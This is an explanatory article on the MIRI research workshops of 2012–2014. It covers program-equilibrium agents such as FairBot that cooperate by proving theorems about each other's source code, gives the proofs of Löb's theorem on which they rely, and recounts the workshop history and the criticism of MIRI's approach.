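# Modal agents and robust cooperation: the MIRI research workshops of 2012 to 2014

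## The prisoner's dilemma with visible source code, and Löb's theorem

Modal agents are programs that play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by proving theorems about each other's source code. The game is game theory's standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to. Classical theory predicts that both will defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate with each other even when written separately and in different languages, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The paper's six authors developed the work in April 2013 at a workshop in Berkeley, California, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. It was one of seven workshops on logic, probability and decision theory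 that MIRI held between November 2012 and May 2014.

The work draws on research from the 1980s about games between programs that can read each other's source code, and on a theorem in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### The case for defection

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

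| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Row does one point better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column, so defection *dominates* cooperation. Both defect and get 0, although they could each have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

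Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by that order alone: defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. The last of these, here −1, is called the "sucker's payoff".

Some theorists have resisted the conclusion that rational players defect. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discusses an argument that Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. If both players are perfectly rational and know it, the argument goes, they will reason identically because they are in identical positions. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so Row should cooperate, since mutual cooperation is better for both players. The weak point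 is the step from "we will choose alike" to "I should choose as if my choice settled yours". That step raises questions about free and backward causation that Howard wanted to avoid, so he replaced the players with computer programs and made no assumption about their rationality. The economist K. G. Binmore had already suggested studying players who wear their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode the full text of a program) on their foreheads, though Barasz and colleagues note that he still thought cooperation in this game irrational.

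### Programs that read each other

In the visible-source prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that must always halt. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move, and the players collect the payoffs in the table.

The simplest entrants ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Howard's program, which he named MIRROR and later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

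CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but a text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. CliqueBot can instead be written as a *quine*, a program that rebuilds its own source code from a partial copy. Howard gave a version in English, in which a set of instructions is followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instructions checks that a submitted text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Only the instructions together with their quotation pass this check. Howard's appendix implements this as a 37-line BASIC program, consisting of 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines as data, and a line that reads END.

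In this game, DefectBot is no longer the best choice against every opponent. Defecting still earns one point more than cooperating if the opponent's move is held fixed, but the players choose programs rather than moves, and the choice of program can change what the opponent does. Against CliqueBot, submitting DefectBot earns 0 points and submitting CliqueBot earns 2.

Tennenholtz (2004) generalized this reasoning in *Program Equilibrium*. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one while the other player's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose moves are programs. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the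 switcher gets 0 or −1 instead of 2.

Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, since no agent can earn more than 0 against DefectBot. Visible source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium to the game without removing the one where both players defect. Two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3.

Several people came up with CliqueBot. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard learned of just as his own article was going to press. Tennenholtz later reached the same idea from computer science, where he was thinking of software agents that act for their owners on the internet. He proved that in any game, programs that compare texts can sustain every combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma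 of the table, that payoff is 0.

Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot, in which every program meets the other nine once. His payoffs were slightly different, with 1 point for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. Each DefectBot ends with 9 points and each CliqueBot with 13, because a CliqueBot defects against the five DefectBots and cooperates with the other four CliqueBots.

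CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

Howard's program cooperates with almost no other program, a weakness he recognized himself. Adding a few spaces to one line of the program and adjusting the matching line of data produces a second program that behaves the same way for every practical purpose, but the two defect against each other. Versions in different languages also defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee specified his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two founding examples of cooperation between programs would have defected against each other.

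There are partial repairs. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs with different code elsewhere could still recognise each other. This also answered the complaint that two identical programs are really one player and face no true dilemma. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* extended the self-recognising program to also accept similar programs. A programmer could instead supply a list of acceptable opponents, but then programmers have to anticipate one another, and the program does not work out for itself whether a stranger is worth cooperating with.

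### Why simulation does not finish

Program A could judge program B by its behaviour rather than the wording of its code, by running B with A's own code as input. This works well against CooperateBot, DefectBot and many others, but it fails when B uses the same method. A runs B, which runs a copy of A, which runs B again, and so on without end.

Faster hardware does not help, because the problem is the number of steps. If A simulates the whole of B's run and then acts on the result, A's run takes more steps than B's. If B does the same with A, B's run also takes more steps than A's. Both cannot be true if the runs are finite, so at least one of the programs never halts.

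Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for N steps and defects if the simulation has not finished by then. Two such programs with the same N will both hit the limit and defect. A program with a much larger N can predict one with a smaller N, but there is always a larger N, and Howard concluded that no program could predict all others. Randomness can end the regress of mutual simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent. The researchers at the 2013 workshop instead replaced simulation with proof.

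### What it means for arithmetic to prove something about a program

A reader can prove what a program will do without running it. For example, a program might perform a calculation that takes a thousand years, then defect regardless of the answer. Anyone who reads the last line and sees that the calculation ends can tell that the program will defect.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference. A program can check a proof mechanically, so it can search for a proof of a given sentence by checking every possible text, shortest first. Without a limit, the search will find a proof if one exists and run forever if none does. For simplicity, LaVictoire and colleagues let their agents consult an imaginary oracle that reports whether a proof exists, and they note that versions with a limit on proof length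 are possible.

The axioms are those of *Peano arithmetic* (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. They give the basic properties of zero, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction: if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a number, then it is true of every number. Logicians write PA ⊢ P for "PA proves P".

PA is a theory about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code strings of symbols as numbers. Formulas and proofs are strings, so they have code numbers. Whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence P can be checked by calculation, and a formula of arithmetic can express that check. "There is a number that codes a proof of P in PA" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Its abbreviation is □P, read "box P" or "it is provable that P". Source code and the steps of a computation can be coded the same way,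 so "program X cooperates with program Y" is also a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

Three claims now lie close together, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

- *P is true.* This is a claim about numbers, or through the coding about what some program does.
- *PA ⊢ P.* This is a claim about PA, made from outside it: a proof of P exists. It is the same as saying that the sentence □P is true.
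- *PA ⊢ □P.* This claim is also about PA, but the sentence that PA proves is now □P. Somewhere there is a proof whose last line is "a proof of P exists".

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) distinguishes the two by how they are used. □P is a sentence that can occur as a line in a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ P is an assertion that people make about PA. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true sentences, then PA ⊢ P guarantees that P is true. The converse fails, since Gödel also showed that some true sentences have no proof in PA. A mathematician who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves P, then P is true" for every P, but PA does not necessarily prove the corresponding sentence □P → P (the arrow means "if … then"). Löb's theorem gives the exact condition under which it does.

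The theorem's proof uses three laws of the box. According to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out such laws explicitly in 1939, and Löb later simplified them.

1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. Given an actual proof of P, PA can carry out the finite calculation that checks it.
2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Put a proof of "if P then Q" together with a proof of P, add one line, and the result is a proof of Q.
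3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P. This is the first law again, but now as something PA itself proves.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, and Howard's quotation trick has a counterpart in arithmetic. Let F be any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, and consider the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has property F". This formula has its own number, say d. Putting d in place of x gives a sentence about the result of putting d into formula number d, and that result is the sentence itself. So for every such F there is a sentence S for which PA proves that S holds if and only if S has property F. Logicians call this the *diagonal lemma*. Its counterpart for programs, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program in any ordinary language can use its own source code.

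### Löb's theorem

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P, "if there is a proof of P, then P", only for those P that it also proves. This is surprising because the sentence seems to express only a harmless confidence in proofs, so one would expect PA to prove it for any P, true or false.

The Open Logic Project (2026), a free logic textbook, motivates the proof of Löb's theorem with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then if X is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is what X states. X is true by supposition, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and Santa Claus exists. The error is the unrestricted use of "is true". Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can define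 provability. Löb's proof is the same argument with "provable" in place of "true", and it uses the assumption □P → P at the one step where the argument must pass from "provable" to "true".

Suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". In symbols, PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P).

1. PA ⊢ S → (□S → P). This is one half of the equivalence.
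2. PA ⊢ □(S → (□S → P)), by the first law.
3. PA ⊢ □S → □(□S → P), by the second law.
4. PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □P), by the second law again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. PA ⊢ □S → □□S, by the third law.
6. PA ⊢ □S → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □S → P, from line 6 and the assumption that PA ⊢ □P → P.
8. PA ⊢ S, because line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines S.
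9. PA ⊢ □S, from line 8 by the first law.
10. PA ⊢ P, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument first uses the assumption at line 7. Before that, PA proves that a proof of S would yield a proof of P, which holds for any P.

MIRI's papers cite Löb's theorem so often that LaVictoire wrote a separate introduction to explain why. His short answer, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. This self-reference arises when two programs each act on proofs about the other. The simplest case is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

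Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence "PA is consistent" is ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not". "Not A" is logically equivalent to "if A, then a contradiction", a step that readers may miss, as the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* showed. So ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is □P → P with ⊥ as P. If PA proved this, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥, and PA would be inconsistent.

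### PA+1

Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, and adding this belief to PA as the axiom ¬□⊥ gives the theory PA+1. The box still means provability in PA. If PA is sound, so is PA+1, because the added axiom is true.

DefectBot shows what the axiom adds. PA proves that DefectBot defects against every opponent X, since its code has no other outcome. If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X" is true, but PA cannot prove it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The same argument applies to every sentence, so PA, if consistent, never proves of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA.

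PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, easily proves that PA does not prove "DefectBot cooperates with X". PA proves that DefectBot defects against X, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which the added axiom rules out. PA itself does not prove "DefectBot cooperates with X" and does prove that the sentence is false, but it does not prove that the sentence is unprovable. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential to their construction. It is easy to miss because all three properties can pass for the same thing in ordinary speech.

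By Löb's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom gives PA+2, and repeating the step gives PA+3 and so on. Since PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, it is inconsistent exactly if PA refutes that axiom, meaning that PA proves □⊥. The new axiom of PA+2 is therefore ¬□□⊥.

These stronger theories matter for any program that defects when it finds no proof. Predicting that such a program will defect requires showing that the proof it looks for does not exist. PA cannot show this, because if PA were inconsistent, the search would always succeed and the program would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot. Oesterheld gives this as the reason one of the workshop's programs has to reason in PA+1 about how its opponent treats DefectBot.

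## The MIRI research workshops of 2012 to 2014

The workshops began as MIRI was shifting its main activity from outreach to technical research. From its founding in 2000 until early 2013, the organization was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2004 it consisted only of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that reliably acts for the good of people. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, including the Singularity Summit conference and a long series of essays called the Sequences. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote that by early 2013 the staff thought they had done enough outreach to make technical research the priority.

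Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained their reasons in an October 2013 strategy conversation, which MIRI published as an edited transcript. Yudkowsky thought MIRI should do the work itself because nobody else was solving the problem and he did not expect that to change. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also thought that technical research attracted more capable people than strategy research and got more attention from academics. He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems. Other organizations had also taken over much of the community building and strategy research that MIRI used to do.

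MIRI hoped that the workshops would help it find researchers to hire, introduce more people to its open problems, and produce some solutions.

### The seven workshops

Several workshops dealt with the *Löbian obstacle*, a difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for a program that has to trust a successor built on the same principles. Logical uncertainty was another recurring subject. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption fails when a mathematician or an AI suspects that a conjecture is true but has no proof.

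MIRI's *Research Workshops*, an archive page, gives the dates, places and participants.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Probability as a way around the Löbian obstacle |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Many open problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
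| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical uncertainty |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Various problems in Friendly AI |

The first workshop was an experiment. Yudkowsky spent a week with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They found a new way to define truth using probability, and this success persuaded MIRI to hold more workshops.

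In April 2013 MIRI gathered as many people as it could to work on as many problems as possible. It wanted to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. MIRI announced in March that all twelve participants would meet until 11 April and that the four from November would then continue alone until 24 April, but five people stayed for the full three weeks. The group made the most progress on the definition of truth, cooperation between programs, and Benja Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. The work on cooperation built on ideas that Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin, brought with him.

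The remaining 2013 workshops lasted a week each and had narrower subjects. Muehlhauser judged that the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one. The main result in July was about learning mathematics from examples. It concerned programs that check more and more numbers and, in the limit, become certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have property F", where a calculation can settle whether a given number has F. The participants proved that such a program can end up giving probability zero to true statements of the more complex form "for every number there is another number such that …". The twin prime conjecture has this form. It says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two.

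The September workshop on decision theory included Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked on the subject but were not MIRI employees. Its participants also extended the April work on cooperation. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University hosted the November workshop, the only one held outside Berkeley. Work left unfinished there continued in December. All nine people at the May 2014 workshop had attended before. Yudkowsky was the only person who attended all seven workshops.

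Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on its open problems, which the participants then worked on together. Seven visitors came only for the first day, including the mathematician Nik Weaver, who gave a tutorial in December on his reply to a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

The five workshops of 2013 had 35 different participants. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three of the 35 held university posts at assistant professor level or higher. MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, and their median score was 8.5 out of 10. Between June and the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

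### Defining truth with probability

Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence S that is true if and only if S is not true. In November 2012, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found that a theory can express the *probability* of its own sentences without this contradiction, which MIRI calls a "loophole".

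Let P(S) be the probability that the theory gives to the sentence S. The theory can also contain sentences about P, such as "P(S) is less than ½". The theory must represent its own probabilities accurately to any finite precision. If P(S) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the theory must give probability 1 to the sentence "P(S) lies strictly between a and b".

The sentence that causes trouble for truth has a counterpart here. Let S be equivalent to "P(S) is less than ½".

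- Suppose P(S) is less than ½. Then the theory gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(S) is less than ½". That sentence is equivalent to S, so P(S) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
- Suppose P(S) is more than ½. Then the theory gives probability 1 to "P(S) is more than ½", which implies that S is false. So P(S) is 0, which is again a contradiction.
- Suppose P(S) is exactly ½. The theory is then certain that P(S) is within a millionth of ½, or within any other margin. It is not certain whether P(S) is below ½, and no contradiction follows.

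In Yudkowsky's October 2013 summary, Christiano's view of the result was that the undefinability of truth comes from demanding infinite precision. The participants used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities meeting the requirement exist for all sentences together. The proof does not construct these probabilities, so it gives no procedure a program could run.

MIRI said the result was apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system that reasons about itself. The same method gives a version of set theory in which any property defines a set, an assumption that leads to contradictions in ordinary set theory. MIRI also suggested that the method might help with Löb's theorem, but nobody had tried this yet. The April participants improved the requirement on P, and Christiano presented later work on the subject at Harvard in October 2013.

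### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had been working on the Löbian obstacle since at least the summer of 2009. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper about it to the April workshop, revised it heavily based on the work there, and published it in June 2013. The paper is about *tiling agents*, which build successors with the same design and goals as themselves, so the design repeats like a tile. An AI that rewrites its own code is one example, since the new version is a successor to the old one.

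Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it has proved in PA that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot list the successor's future actions, because the successor may be more capable or may face situations that nobody has foreseen. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in PA that each action is safe. To conclude that the successor is safe, the agent needs to establish, for every action b,

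□(b is safe) → (b is safe).

This has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only if it also proves P. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could already prove this itself. To approve the successor, the agent would have to check all the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one.

The agent can escape this by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. It might, for example, add every sentence □P → P to PA as an axiom and build a successor that reasons in PA alone. But that successor will then need a still weaker theory for its own successor. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although the aim was to build agents at least as capable as their makers. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism was one attempt to avoid this loss.

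In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that a future theory of AI might never run into the obstacle, or that the obstacle might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on and was a way to start on the wider problem of systems that reason about themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had attended the April workshop, replied that he had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and had each time taken him to mean that it was a minor obstacle to AI. Steinhardt said he was much more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what people want.

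MIRI later moved from proofs to *logical inductors*, systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Löb's theorem does not affect these systems, so the change partly overcame the obstacle to self-trust. The change also removed the kind of cooperation found in April 2013, which depends on the same theorem.

### The December reports

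Results from the earlier workshops had been slow to appear, even as drafts, so participants in the December 2013 workshop set aside time during the workshop and in the days just after it to write up what they had found. They produced seven short reports, which Fallenstein introduced in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013).

One report, by Jeremy Hahn, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose a program is given the fact that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property Q, and has no other information about Q. For an arbitrary number n in that range, the program should assign probability 0.9 to the statement that n has Q. Fallenstein wrote that the best earlier proposal, by the July participant Abram Demski, fails this test. If n has a short description, the proposal gives a probability of about 0.5.

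Demski's method builds a set of beliefs by drawing sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely to come early, and accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted. If n has a short description, "n has Q" and its negation are both short sentences. The method will probably draw one of them early, when either would still be consistent with the 90% figure. Both are equally likely to come first, so "n has Q" gets a probability of about 0.5.

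Yudkowsky's report, *The Procrastination Paradox*, shows how agents could trust their successors too much. It considers an endless line of agents, each able to prove that anything its successor proves is true. Their goal is for one of them to eventually press a button. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or leave it alone after proving that a later agent will press it. Because the first agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button either way, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and all of them have proved something false.

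Weakening the trust avoids this result. Fallenstein described an endless sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent, a weaker claim than that everything the next theory proves is true. MIRI lists two more reports by Fallenstein, one on how parametric polymorphism loses mathematical strength and one on the 5-and-10 problem in decision theory. The other two reports are Nate Soares's *Fallenstein's Monster* and one by Nisan Stiennon on theories that refer to themselves in their own definitions.

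### How MIRI and its critics judged the work

Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI made about as much public progress on Friendly AI research in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012 combined. He did not find this especially surprising, since 2013 was the first year MIRI had tried to make such progress. The earlier public work consisted of a few non-technical pieces, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. He also believed that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year, though outsiders could not check this.

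The workshops led to hiring. Muehlhauser expected two of the 2013 participants to join the staff in the first half of 2014, and in March he announced that MIRI had hired two new Friendly AI researchers. Soares, then at Google, was among those the workshops drew in, and he prepared by working through several textbooks from MIRI's published reading list. He and Fallenstein later wrote MIRI's technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It has sections on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, their name for how an agent can reason about systems more intelligent than itself.

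The workshops did less to start research elsewhere. Muehlhauser had hoped that more participants would do independent work on Friendly AI. He thought that people who approach the problems only as interesting mathematics tend to drift to nearby questions that are useless for AI safety. Yet he also wanted MIRI to present its problems as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science, so that people with no interest in Friendly AI could work on them. The two views are hard to combine, because a mathematician who is given a problem in that form has no reason to avoid the useless questions nearby.

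He also listed weaknesses in the workshops themselves. Almost all the participants were under 30 and few had published much. More experienced researchers would have known more related results and been better at writing for peer review. When he approached leading researchers, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to spend. Steinhardt made a related criticism in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, summarized in MIRI (2014). He thought differences in culture and ways of communicating kept other researchers away more than the length of MIRI's arguments did. To interest them in AI safety, he would have pointed to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones.

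Steinhardt also questioned MIRI's strategy in the October 2013 conversation, as did Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysics researcher at Stanford. Karnofsky argued that the problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large academic field, comparable to string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI and less with whichever academics happened to be interested. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. In MIRI's (2014) summary of disagreements, he also held that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky answered that good behaviour in past tests would not guarantee good behaviour from a much more intelligent system in new circumstances.

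Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to involve academics. They thought a description in plain English was enough, since academics are trained to formalize problems they understand. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would first have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem itself.

These criticisms were mostly about MIRI's general approach, and the participants said little about the workshops' results. Near the end, Karnofsky pointed out that they had not yet discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was a good one. Steinhardt said he had only skimmed the tiling agents paper.

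### How the cooperation paper came about

The paper on cooperation between programs came closer than most of MIRI's work to what Muehlhauser wanted. It addressed a standard problem in game theory, cited work going back to the 1980s and proved formal theorems. Its ideas had developed online before the workshops. MIRI held a meeting on decision theory in March 2010 that led to a mailing list. Much of the later progress on that list came from people outside the organization, including Slepnev and Dai.

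In 2010 Slepnev published the program now called FairBot on LessWrong, a group blog that MIRI ran. He proved in an unpublished 2012 draft that FairBot cooperates with itself, and LaVictoire and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission. LaVictoire also wrote a series of LessWrong posts in 2012 about formal versions of decision theories. In one, he described Masquerade, an agent that had most of the properties he wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

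The April 2013 workshop produced a better agent, PrudentBot, with the help of software. Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that works out the result of a match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. LaVictoire recalled that the group found nothing better than Masquerade until they had this program. The participants nicknamed the matches "modal combat".

LaVictoire announced the preprint on LessWrong in 2013 as one of three projects from the April workshop, and Yudkowsky described the results in a talk at MIT that October. The six authors posted the paper on the arXiv preprint server on 22 January 2014. On 17 May, MIRI announced in *New Paper* (2014) that a workshop at AAAI-14, a large conference on artificial intelligence, had accepted a shorter version with LaVictoire as first author. The authors also released the software for working out matches. Barasz and colleagues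 revised the longer paper in April 2021.

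## FairBot and cooperation from mutual proof

FairBot takes the source code of an opponent X and searches for a proof in PA that X cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. Write FB(X) for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with X" and X(FB) for "X cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's rule is then

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

PA proves this equivalence for every X because the equivalence only restates FairBot's code. The right-hand side has a box because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that X cooperates with it. Like CliqueBot, FairBot refers to its own source code, but only to formulate the statement that X cooperates with FairBot.

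FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. It cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would earn one more point by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by defecting against CooperateBot.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with a program X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A sound theory proves only true statements, so X does cooperate. This holds however X works.

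AFairBot whose proof system was merely consistent could still be exploited. The theory PA+¬Con(PA) is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but the theory is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. Suppose a program X cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. X always defects, but PA+¬Con(PA) proves that X cooperates. A FairBot that searched for proofs in this theory would therefore cooperate with X and get the sucker's payoff.

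### Slepnev's puzzles

Vladimir Slepnev presented the idea as two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a LessWrong post. In the easier one, a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. Löb's theorem implies that the program returns 1, although both answers look consistent. If P is the sentence "the program returns 1", the code guarantees □P → P, so PA proves P.

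In the harder puzzle, two programs each search for a proof that both return the same value, where returning 1 stands for cooperating. The programs may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Slepnev imagined one as an AI built by humans and the other as an AI built by extraterrestrials. He meant the puzzle to formalize a strategy of Yudkowsky's: cooperate if and only if I expect you to cooperate if and only if I do. Slepnev had a tentative proof that the two programs cooperate, but he had studied the logic for only four days and warned that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete. Other readers then checked it.

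Barasz and colleagues credit this post with FairBot, although Slepnev's program looks for a proof that the two moves match, not for a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the search has no limit, the two programs always make the same move:

- Suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. A proof that Slepnev's program cooperates would then also show that the moves match, and the program would act on it. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the program cooperates.
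- Suppose Slepnev's program cooperates. Then PA proves that the moves match. PA also proves that the program cooperates, since it can check the proof the program found. So PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

One objection in the comments on Slepnev's post concerned an opponent that always defects, which readers called Defection Rock. Slepnev argued that his program defects against it. If the program cooperated, it would have a proof that the moves match when they do not, so its proof checker would be wrong. But this argument seems to defeat itself, because it is short enough that the program should find it. The program would then conclude that both players defect, so their moves match, and it would cooperate. Slepnev replied that the program cannot use the argument, which assumes that the proof checker is correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the program's theory cannot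 prove that its own proof checker is correct.

Another reader suggested adding a line of code to make a program return 1 whenever it was about to return 0, reasoning that the two programs must end up with the same value anyway. Slepnev pointed out that such a program would cooperate with everyone.

### Two proofs that FairBots cooperate

Suppose FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, and let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's rule gives PA ⊢ □P → P, so PA ⊢ P by Löb's theorem. Both copies therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

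This proof relies on the two players being the same program, and CliqueBot also cooperates with its exact copy. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two different implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
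2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since PA proves B, FairBot₁ finds a proof that FairBot₂ cooperates, and it cooperates. FairBot₂ does the same with A.

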